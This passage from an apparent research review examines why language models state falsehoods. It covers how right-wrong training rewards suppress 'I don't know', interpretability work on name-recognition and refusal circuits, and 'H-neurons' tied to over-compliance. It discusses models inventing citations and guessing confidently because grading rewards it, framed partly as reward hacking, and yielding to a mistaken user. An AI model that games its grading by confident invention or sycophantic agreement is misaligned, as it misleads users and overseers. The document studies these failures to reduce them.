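Scoring rules affect models more directly in reinforcement learning, because they are part of the training itself. Many developers now train models on mathematics, code and factual questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else.

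In GRPO, a common version of this training, the model answers the same question several times. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and any other response earns 0, and two of eight answers are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is 0.25, so the right answers are 0.75 above it, and the wrong answers and the "I don't know" are all 0.25 below it. *TruthRL* (2025) points out that this kind of reward treats an invented answer and an admission of ignorance as equally bad.

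If none of the eight answers is right, they all score zero and the question has no effect on the model. Right-wrong rewards therefore never directly teach a model to guess on questions that it always gets wrong. The model will stop abstaining on those questions only if the habit of guessing spreads from questions that it sometimes gets right.

Some evidence suggests that habits spread in this way. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained a model with 3 billion parameters to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. Before this training, they measured how much an update on one problem would shift the model's verdict on others. Verdicts on problems where the statement didn't follow would shift about as much from an update on a problem where it did follow as from an update on one where it didn't. They compare the effect to moving a single bias that all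 the problems share.

### Abstention before and after training on right-wrong rewards

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they invited the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned nothing.

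They then tested the models on three sets of questions that nobody could answer, such as word problems with a missing number. Refusal rates fell for every model on all three sets. On one set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the questions before training and 8% afterwards, while the other three models ended at 0 or 1%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already attempted 70% of that set before this training, so right-wrong rewards made an existing tendency worse.

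The choice of training problems may matter as much as the reward. All of them had a solution, so "I don't know" was never the right response. When Shi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded refusals on those, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 85% of unanswerable problems instead of 8%. Refusals on solvable problems still earned nothing. A model can apparently keep refusing if some refusals are rewarded during training, although detecting that a problem lacks a number is different from detecting a gap in the model's own knowledge, such as a forgotten date.

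*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on factual questions. Using Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into Google, it compared only telling two models to abstain when uncertain with training them on the same kind of question.

| Model | Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None, only a prompt | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
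| Llama 3.1 8B | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Right-wrong rewards | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None, only a prompt | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.1% | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Right-wrong rewards | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |

Right-wrong rewards eliminated abstention in both models but raised the error rate only in Qwen. Llama had rarely abstained, and its accuracy rose by almost 18 points. Qwen had abstained on a third of the questions, and its accuracy rose by only 14 points. Whether a fall in abstention leads to more falsehoods therefore depends on how often the model used to abstain and how much its accuracy improves.

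Ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, which uses no rewards, also eliminated abstention and left both models with more errors than right-wrong rewards did. This fits the finding by Kang and colleagues that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it saw for such questions in fine-tuning. Any training in which every question gets an answer can remove abstention, whether or not it uses right-wrong rewards.

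Mohamadi and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of the reward, using Qwen3-1.7B and 80,000 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. They trained copies of the model with different penalties for errors but the same data and nearly the same settings. They told all the copies that they could say "I don't know".

With no penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones, and its errors fell below 2%. For the larger Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics, a penalty of 1 cut errors from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by only about a percentage point.

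*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on multiple-choice medical questions. Raising the reward for "I don't know" from −0.5 to 0.3 made the small model Granite-3.3-2B go from almost never abstaining to always abstaining.

These experiments are good evidence that the reward can determine whether a model guesses. But they all used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and most trained on a single kind of task. Commercial developers mix many kinds of reward and rarely publish the details, so outsiders can't tell how much of a particular chatbot's guessing comes from right-wrong rewards.

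### Objections and replies

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, objects that Kalai and colleagues name both lack of knowledge and bad incentives as causes but don't separate them in an experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them with 900 questions about case law, science and medicine. The requested source was real but obscure in some questions and nonexistent in others. A model that invents citations only because it can't recall real ones should invent them about equally often in both cases. If rewards are the cause, the rates should differ, because an honest answer would name a source in the first case and decline in the second.

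Across twelve versions of open models, the rate of invented citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. But the increase was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted, and an analysis of fifteen versions gave the same result. Post-trained models invented many more citations when users asked for citations, but this might only reflect that these models are better at doing what users ask. Naboulsi concludes that researchers would need to change the reward during training to show that it causes the inventions. Mohamadi and colleagues did that for logic and mathematics, but not for citations.

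Another objection is that separate hallucination tests already exist, so the others don't need to change. Kalai and colleagues reply that a few such tests can't outweigh the many that reward guessing, and that hallucination tests seldom appear on the leaderboards developers care about. OpenAI argues similarly about web search, which some hope will solve the problem. Search lets a model answer more questions, but right-wrong grading still favours a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

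Mohsin and colleagues consider hallucination inevitable, but they agree that grading answers only as right or wrong encourages models to make things up. They extend the argument to the reward models used in RLHF.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge some weaknesses of open rubrics. Real users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test that doesn't mention scoring is closer to normal use. Giving every error the same penalty also means a wrong acronym counts as much as a wrong load limit for a lift. A model could therefore do well on open rubrics and still misjudge how careful to be when a user asks about a load limit.

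### What this implies for training honesty

If rewards teach models to guess, developers can change the rewards. This makes the explanation more hopeful than those that blame missing knowledge or a model's inability to recognize what it doesn't know. Telling a trained model about the stakes is much less effective than changing the rewards. Changing public tests would probably work slowly, by making it easier for developers to adopt methods that reduce accuracy somewhat.

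The obvious next step is to train with open rubrics as well, so that one model learns to follow whatever threshold the prompt states. Early results are mixed. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a single model on varying penalties. It responded in the right direction but only weakly, and did not match models trained for one penalty each. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, making the reward depend on the stated threshold brought no clear improvement. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports more success, with fine control over the threshold and little loss of general ability. OpenAI suggests checking such claims by comparing a model's accuracy and error rates at many thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, for example, at least nine in ten of its answers should be right.

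A penalty that works well in a test can also fail as a training reward. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes its results as "the dynamical caveat" to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, because training with penalties can collapse into constant abstention. Bottman and Oblomkov saw this happen with a small model on school mathematics problems, where it was right about 70% of the time when it answered. With a penalty equivalent to about 3, the model kept answering most problems. With one equivalent to about 9, it ended up answering at most 3% of them in both runs, although it should still have attempted every problem that it had more than a 90% chance of getting right.

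## How models recognise names they know

Penalties for errors can train a model to abstain, but the model also needs a way to identify which questions to abstain on. When researchers at Anthropic asked the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model which sport Michael Batkin plays, it replied that it couldn't find a sports figure of that name. When they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write.

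One explanation is that models state falsehoods confidently when a mechanism that usually works fails. On this account, the model has an internal signal for "I know this name", which suppresses "I don't know" when it is active. Batkin's name didn't activate the signal. Karpathy's name did, so the model answered even though it apparently couldn't recall a paper he had written.

### Known and unknown names in Gemma 2

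A language model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer of the network updates. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite these vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of the directions correspond to a recognisable concept. Researchers can test what a direction does by steering, which means adding it to the vector while the model runs:

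$$x^{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push.

Ferrando and colleagues used both tools on Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata and had the base model complete statements about them, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

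They then looked for directions that were active on known names but not on unknown ones, or the reverse. To find directions that worked for every kind of name, they ranked each one by its worst result among players, films, cities and songs. The best directions were in the middle layers. One was active on altered names, such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another was active on the real names. The "unknown" directions were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

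For the steering test, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown names. It refused some without steering. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of name, and also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write to this direction, refusals fell sharply.

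Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, although in one case it made the model invent facts about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. This change most resembles a misfire, so the experiment supports the account less strongly than the near-total refusals suggest. The added vectors were also about twice as long as the model's own, much larger than anything in normal use. Effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

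The autoencoders had learned their directions from the base model alone, so the signal exists before post-training. Google fine-tuned the chat model partly on examples that encourage refusals, and Ferrando and colleagues infer that this training connected refusal to a signal the model already had. The signal also affects recall. Some parts of the model's attention layers, called heads, fetch facts about a name and attend more to known names than unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction weakened this attention even for known names.

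### A dispute over steering

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) later found much weaker control over refusals in the same 2-billion-parameter chat model. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, they asked it about made-up things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and about real ones. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, separated the two perfectly from the fifth layer onwards. They also found an autoencoder feature that was active on 88% of the fake names and none of the real ones, but amplifying it up to 50 times did not change the number of refusals.

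The difference may come from where each team intervened. Ferrando and colleagues took their directions from the middle layers, while this feature is in layer 22 of 26, after the heads that fetch facts, which Ferrando and colleagues found in layers 18 and 20. A feature that late may record that a name is unfamiliar without influencing what the model does next. Galeone and colleagues had more success with a direction that favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately". Using this direction lowered the rate of made-up answers from about 70% to 40%.

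They also argue that the gap between detecting a fake name and refusing to answer comes from pretraining, because the angle between their detection and refusal directions was almost the same before and after instruction tuning. But they calculated both directions from the model's output weights, so the result may show only that tuning left those weights nearly unchanged.

### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

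Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how the model produced its answers about Batkin and Karpathy. The researchers drew graphs showing how internal features, which resemble the directions above, raise or lower the probability of the next token.

Without the chat format, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and declined to answer. The graph for the refusal contained a group of "can't answer" features that the chat format activates, whatever the user asks. A second group, for unfamiliar names, strengthens the "can't answer" features and seems to be active for any name unless something suppresses it. Michael Jordan's name activates "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppress both groups, and the model answers "Basketball".

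The model therefore declines to answer by default, and a familiar name overrides that default. This is practical because a model can't learn a separate response to every name it has never seen.

To check the graph, Anthropic's researchers strengthened the "known answer" features while the model answered a question about Batkin, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features for Michael Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words like "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model refuse to answer about Jordan, and most interventions had to be very strong to have an interesting effect. The researchers concluded that they had identified only part of the mechanism.

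Asked about Karpathy, the model named the paper "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". Some of the "known" features from the Jordan graph were also active, though more weakly, and suppressing them enough made the model refuse. Asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model refused without any intervention, but strengthening the "known answer" features made it invent an answer.

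| | The model can recall the fact | The model can't recall the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Correct answer, such as Michael Jordan's sport | Falsehood, such as the paper by "Karpathy" |
| **Unfamiliar name** | Needless refusal | "I don't know", as for Michael Batkin |

The Karpathy experiment is the most direct evidence that a misfire caused a particular falsehood, because removing the suspected cause removed the falsehood. But it is a single case, and the study presents examples in which the method worked.

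A misfire also doesn't explain why the model chose that title. The researchers consider the title a reasonable guess, since Karpathy and the paper are both associated with deep learning. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that 40 to 70% of wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer, such as a better-known film director. But fame alone is a poor explanation. On questions about scientists in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, every model tested made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Claude at its "low" setting erred 17% of the time in those cases and 34% in the others. A specific association, such as Karpathy's with deep learning, seems to matter more.

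### Some questions make guessing easier

The kind of question also affects whether a model makes up an answer. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, propose that some relations offer a shortcut. To find a landmark's country, a model may be able to apply roughly the same simple transformation to any landmark's vector. Even for an invented landmark, such as "Tedoso Hall", the transformation still produces something that looks like a country, which the model can give as its answer. Finding a company's chief executive depends more on knowing the particular company.

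They measured how well a simple transformation fits each relation. For relation $r$, they fitted a matrix $W_r$ and a vector $b_r$ that turn the model's vector for a subject, $s$, into a prediction of its vector for the answer:

$$\hat{o} = W_r s + b_r.$$

They fitted these on three quarters of a set of real examples and tested them on the rest. The linearity score is the average improvement in direction over using the subject's vector unchanged,

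$$\Delta\cos = \mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat{o}, o) - \cos(s, o)\right],$$

where $o$ is the vector for the right answer and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way. In the examples they give, the score was 0.94 for a landmark's country, 0.92 for a star's constellation and 0.62 for a company's chief executive.

They then asked four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about 200 invented subjects for each of 15 relations, and counted any specific answer as a hallucination. A relation's linearity correlated positively with its hallucination rate in all four models, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84. The correlation was 0.90 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3 and 0.58 for the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large. These estimates are imprecise because there were only 15 relations. A measured correlation of 0.58, for example, is compatible with a true value from about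 0.1 to 0.84.

The correlations also don't prove that the shortcut causes the falsehoods. There are only 88 constellations but a vast number of possible chief executives, so a constellation may just be easier to guess. Lu and colleagues found that linearity still helped to predict hallucination after they accounted for how concentrated the answers were, but they couldn't fully separate the two explanations. They didn't alter the models' vectors to see whether the answers changed.

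On questions about real subjects, models answered more accurately when linearity was higher. Their wrong answers were also more often of the right type, such as a real country. The same structure may therefore help a model both learn facts and produce believable falsehoods.

These results are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the misfire account. If the signal depended only on whether a name was familiar, a model should refuse about equally often for every relation, since all the subjects were invented. However, the relations involved different kinds of subject, and an invented company might seem more familiar than an invented star. A correlation of about 0.7 remained after controlling for ratings of how real the names seemed, but those ratings came from another language model and may not reflect how familiar the names were to the tested models.

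### Evidence from larger models

In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) avoided that problem by asking several questions about the same invented things. They recombined parts of real names and terms into more than 60,000 new ones, such as "Battle for Wagner", and removed any that appeared in a corpus of over 2.3 trillion tokens. Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. A question that assumes the thing exists seems to prompt an answer even when the model could have recognised that the thing was made up.

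Jung and Gonen also tested larger models on a subset of about 1,000 invented terms. The table shows how often each model failed to abstain.

| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 26% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11% | 51% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3% | 8% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 4% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always expressed doubt about invented terms when asked about them directly, but when asked what they meant, it explained about a third of them. For invented events and creative works, however, it failed to abstain on about 29% of both kinds of question. Jung and Gonen did not examine the models' internal states, so the falsehoods could come from a recognition signal that misfired, perhaps because the names contain familiar parts, or from a correct signal that failed to stop the answer.

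*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used probes on the internal state of a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, to detect made-up entities in its long answers. The probes achieved an AUROC of 0.87, versus 0.71 for a method that compares the meanings of several sampled answers. This shows that the model's internal state contains useful information about which entities it has made up, but not that the model has a refusal mechanism like Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

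Asking a model which names it recognises is a weak guide to what it knows about them. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, first measured what 36 recent models could correctly recall about thousands of people, tools and other named things. They then asked models from three developers which of two names they recognised better. A model's choices correlated at about 0.6 with how widely the other models knew the names, but at about zero with what that model itself had recalled. The models almost never chose a fictional name over one they knew. These choices could therefore help to detect an invented person, but not to determine whether a particular model knows anything about a real one.

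### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact a user asks for. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) compared recognising a name with knowing the fact in four Polish chat models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters. In every model, a probe separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Simple measures of the models' activity also separated famous names from obscure real ones.

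The models' answers were much less reliable. Brzezinka asked each model five times to describe each of 42 famous athletes in one sentence. The largest model was correct all five times for 19 athletes, and the smallest for none. A common mistake was to identify someone correctly and then add an invented achievement, such as a world championship that the footballer Robert Lewandowski never won. Some of the failures came from strict grading and answers that were cut off. Under a more lenient rule, the counts rose to 33 and 6.

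A perfect test of whether a name is familiar would not have prevented the false claim about Lewandowski, whose name the models very likely recognised. Mistaken recognition does not explain their answers about invented athletes either, because their internal states clearly distinguished invented names from famous ones. Yet the four models refused only twice in 2,520 answers about famous, obscure and invented athletes. These models seem to lack an effective link between the recognition signal and refusal.

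Models often know some facts about a name but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that Gemma 2 2B had neither fully known nor fully forgotten 1,865 of 3,669 players, films, cities and songs. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, gives an example from the same model. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering its recognition features still worked on this false belief.

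Models may also have a more specific signal for whether they can recall a particular fact. Tamoyan and colleagues trained probes to predict this from the question in Gemma 2, and reached an AUROC of about 0.90. They counted a fact as known if most of its tokens that could be classified were among the model's 500 most likely predictions, and as forgotten if most were in the least likely 30% of the vocabulary. This is easier than predicting whether an answer will be correct, because a model can easily answer wrongly when the right answer is among its top 500 predictions. Ferrando and colleagues tried to separate right from wrong answers in an earlier Gemma chat model, and their best single direction had an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on text about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

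None of these experiments measures what share of falsehoods comes from misfires. To find out, researchers could collect a large sample of a model's ordinary false answers, suppress the "known" features and count how often the model then abstains. They would also have to check that it still answers questions it normally gets right, because a strong enough intervention can make a model refuse almost any question.

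### Linking refusal to the fact

The findings in Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Haiku are encouraging for honesty about unfamiliar people and things. Developers don't have to teach models to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, because pretraining already does, and fine-tuning can connect this ability to refusal. That connection can presumably weaken if developers later fine-tune the model to answer questions about unfamiliar names.

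If training rewards refusals only for obscure names, a model can do well by judging how familiar the name is. It will then keep inventing papers by well-known people such as Karpathy, and may refuse questions about obscure people that it could have answered. Jung and Gonen found a possible sign of such unnecessary refusals: the models that abstained most often on invented things also tended to abstain more on common real ones.

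To teach a better rule, developers could include refusal examples that ask for facts about famous people that the particular model doesn't know. The same people should also appear in questions the model can answer, so that the name alone doesn't reveal whether to refuse. Some examples should contain a false premise, such as a question about when an invented battle happened. This training will work less well if the model's signal about individual facts is worse than its signal about names, and the harder tests so far suggest that it is considerably worse.

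## Why models answer despite internal signs of not knowing

The Polish chat models distinguished invented athletes from famous ones internally, yet almost never refused to describe either. Detecting a gap in knowledge and declining to answer therefore seem to be separate steps, and a model can do the first without the second. Vy Nguyen and colleagues argue this in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, describing hallucination as a failure "of control rather than of knowledge".

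One study tested ten chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from five developers, on 3,000 questions. Half had no available answer because they asked about things nobody knows, came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, or needed several documents, one of which the researchers had removed.

### The first word of the reply

Before a model writes anything, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens with which models begin to abstain, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated every other token as the start of an answer. For a question $x$, they define the margin as

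$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the highest score of any answering token and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is the highest score of any abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, so its best answering token was about 26 times as probable as its best abstaining token.

The models always wrote the highest-scoring token, so the sign of the margin determined whether a reply opened like an answer or like an abstention. To check whether the rest of the reply matched its opening, the researchers let the models write up to 256 tokens and classified the whole replies. The sign of the margin matched the classification 97.6% of the time. In most of the exceptions, a model began to answer and then abstained. For these questions at least, the margin could nearly always be used to predict, before the first word, whether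 a model would answer or abstain.

The margin also distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions, with an average AUROC of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But it was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models answered them. That share ranged from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

The models made the opposite mistake about as often, abstaining on 29% of the answerable questions. Qwen 3.5 9B, which answered the fewest unanswerable questions, abstained on 45% of the answerable ones. These figures don't show a general bias towards answering. The margin's AUROC of 0.81 means that its values for the two kinds of question overlap, so any cut-off produces mistakes. Showing a failure of control requires evidence that the models had better information than the margin reflected.

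### Switching components off

Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. The outputs of all these components add up, so the margin is approximately a sum of their contributions:

$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k(x)$ is the contribution of component $k$, which is positive if it favours answering, and $\kappa(x)$ collects the remaining terms.

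Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 promising components per model. A fully open gate (1) leaves its component on, and a fully closed gate (0) switches it off. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two versions, one with added pressure to open every gate and the other with added pressure to close them.

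The gates of irrelevant components followed the pressure. The researchers labelled a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, and "abstention-promoting" if its gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open. They kept only components that received the same label in at least eight of ten runs. They call these components, which made up between 2% and 12% of each model's total, the commit-abstain circuit.

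The labels "commitment-promoting" and "abstention-promoting" depend on how a component's effect differs between answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering. Training opens a component's gate, which marks it as commitment-promoting, when the component contributes more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. It closes the gate in the reverse case. The researchers give the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones, which counts as abstention-promoting even though it favours answering both times. By the same rule, a component that had no effect on answerable questions and strongly favoured abstaining on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting.

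This probably explains a result that the researchers found counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 31.7% of all decisions changed from abstaining to answering, and only 3.4% changed the other way. The margin's AUROC fell by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of random components. Despite their name, these components seem to carry much of the model's information about which questions have an answer.

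### Early commitment and weak correction

Models answer anyway mainly because the shift towards abstaining comes late and can be too weak. In all ten models, commitment-promoting components outnumbered abstention-promoting ones over the first 80% of the layers. These labels are hard to interpret, so the running total of the components' contributions on unanswerable questions is better evidence. Over these layers, the total rose towards answering even when the model eventually abstained. When the model abstained, the total then dropped sharply below zero. When it answered, the total kept rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, and the drop that followed was too small to reverse the rise.

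In Anthropic's account of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model refuses by default, whereas here a preference for answering builds up first and later layers have to override it. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different models and kinds of question.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested how strongly each group of components could influence whether a model answers or abstains. When they tripled the output of the abstention-promoting components, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but abstained needlessly more often (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by 100 nearly eliminated needless abstentions in most models. When the researchers multiplied the output of the abstention-promoting components by 100, or even by 1,000, the models still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

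The researchers conclude that the corrective components are too weak to guarantee abstention, but the extreme multiplications are poor evidence for this. They overwhelm nearly everything else in the model, and because only 17 opening tokens count as abstaining, a model reduced to nonsense would almost always count as answering.

### What a small classifier recovers

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the circuit holds information that the models don't use. They trained a small neural network to predict from the components' contributions whether a question was answerable, and let its prediction replace the model's own decision. The results below are averages over the ten models and three question sets.

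| | Model's own margin | Added classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69.2% | 81.4% |
| Answerable questions declined | 32% | 13% |
| Unanswerable questions answered | 30% | 25% |

About four fifths of the classifier's 12.2-point gain comes from answering questions that the models had needlessly declined, so it did much less to stop them from answering when they shouldn't.

The comparison also favours the classifier somewhat, because the researchers tuned its cut-off on labelled questions but left the margin's at zero. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, also rose from 0.78 to 0.86. A classifier trained on random components outside the circuit did no better than the margin. The circuit therefore contains information that is lost when the model combines everything into its final scores. On two question sets the classifier hadn't trained on, its decisions were still 6.9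 points more accurate than the margin's on average. That average includes two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of false answers in individual neurons inside the feed-forward blocks. They put many trivia questions, ten times each, to six chat models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining. All these questions have answers, so the wrong replies are falsehoods in the ordinary sense.

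They measured how much each neuron contributed while the model wrote the words of the answer. For neuron $j$ at token $t$, the contribution is

$$\frac{\lVert h_t^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h_t \rVert},$$

where $h_t$ is the output of the whole block and $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part of it that comes from neuron $j$. They then trained a classifier to pick out the false answers, with a penalty that pushed the weights of most neurons to zero. The neurons left with a positive weight are the "H-neurons", short for hallucination-associated neurons. In every model they made up less than 0.04% of the total.

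On new trivia questions, classifiers using the H-neurons correctly labeled 70% to 84% of answers as true or false, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons. The H-neuron classifiers were also right 66% to 76% of the time on biomedical questions. On questions about made-up things, they were right 72% to 97% of the time for five models but only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

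### A link to compliance

Gao and colleagues suspected that these neurons do more than accompany factual errors. They multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 to 3 and tested the models in four ways. In the first test, questions contained a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. In the second, questions came with a misleading passage. In the third, a user challenged the model's correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the fourth, the model received harmful requests that it should decline.

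Higher activity in the neurons generally made the models more compliant in all four tests, although compliance didn't rise at every step and eventually fell in one small model. The researchers conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy a request even when that means saying something false. If so, inventing an answer and giving way to a mistaken user have a common cause.

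The effect looks modest. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit of the multiplier, going from no activity to triple activity raised compliance by only 7 to 9 points. The test with misleading passages is also ambiguous, because a model that answered from the passage was following the prompt's instructions. The researchers acknowledge that simply turning the neurons down is not enough to control hallucination.

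They also tested whether post-training creates these neurons by applying the classifiers trained on the chat models, unchanged, to the corresponding base models. The classifiers separated true from false answers better than chance in all six base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for the two Mistral models. In most models, post-training also changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of other neurons.

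This is good evidence that the neurons' association with false answers predates post-training. It is weaker evidence that over-compliance predates it, because the compliance tests used only the chat models. A neuron that activates whenever recall is weak would predict errors in a base model even if it had nothing to do with pleasing a user.

### Replication and transfer

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, September 2026) repeated parts of this work on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Detection still worked. For Gemma, the AUROC was 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.81 on trivia, but only 0.63 on questions that people had typed into Google.

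The classifier's choice of neurons was somewhat arbitrary, because its penalty tends to keep one of several neurons that behave alike and drop the rest. Of the 22 neurons selected for Gemma across the three question sets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Repeating the selection on resampled training data gave only partly overlapping groups of neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three question sets. The tiny share of H-neurons therefore measures how few neurons a classifier needs to predict a falsehood, and far more could be involved in producing one.

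Cavus and colleagues then switched the selected neurons off. Gemma's accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, and MedGemma's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 48.6% to 47.7%. They interpret these drops as support for a causal role. But switching off random neurons in the same layers also lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy, to 48.2%, so more than half of the original 2.4-point drop might be unrelated to hallucination.

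The researchers also scored refusals as wrong, so the result is hard to relate to honesty. If a model without its H-neurons replaced wrong guesses with "I don't know", its accuracy would not change. The drop in accuracy shows that the models lost some correct answers, either to errors or to refusals, but not whether they stated fewer falsehoods. The researchers add that they did not check for damage to the models' general abilities.

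Another test suggests that H-neurons are not a general indicator of mistakes. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers in six areas, including law, finance, moral judgement and computer security, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.78 in the area they were trained on and 0.56 in a different one. The paper defined hallucination broadly enough to include misjudging the sentiment of a financial news item. Classifiers transferred better between the three sets of factual questions that Cavus and colleagues used, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

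### Unanswerable questions and forgotten facts

The commit-abstain experiments used questions with no available answer, and Nguyen and colleagues state that they did not study wrong answers to answerable questions. A question about someone's birthday or dissertation title is answerable, even if the model doesn't know the answer.

Answering an "unanswerable" question also need not produce a falsehood, as both of the paper's detailed examples show. One question was whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, which is at least plausible. The other question followed a passage about a Scottish election in which many key Labour figures lost their seats. The question was whose key figures had returned to parliament. Ministral 3B answered that Labour's had not, which agrees with the passage and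 corrects the question. Both answers counted as failures to abstain.

*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) directly compared the two kinds of question in five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. One set of classifiers used internal states from before the models answered, and the other used the probabilities the models gave to the tokens of their answers. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models.

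| Source of the signal | Right or wrong answer | Answerable or unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
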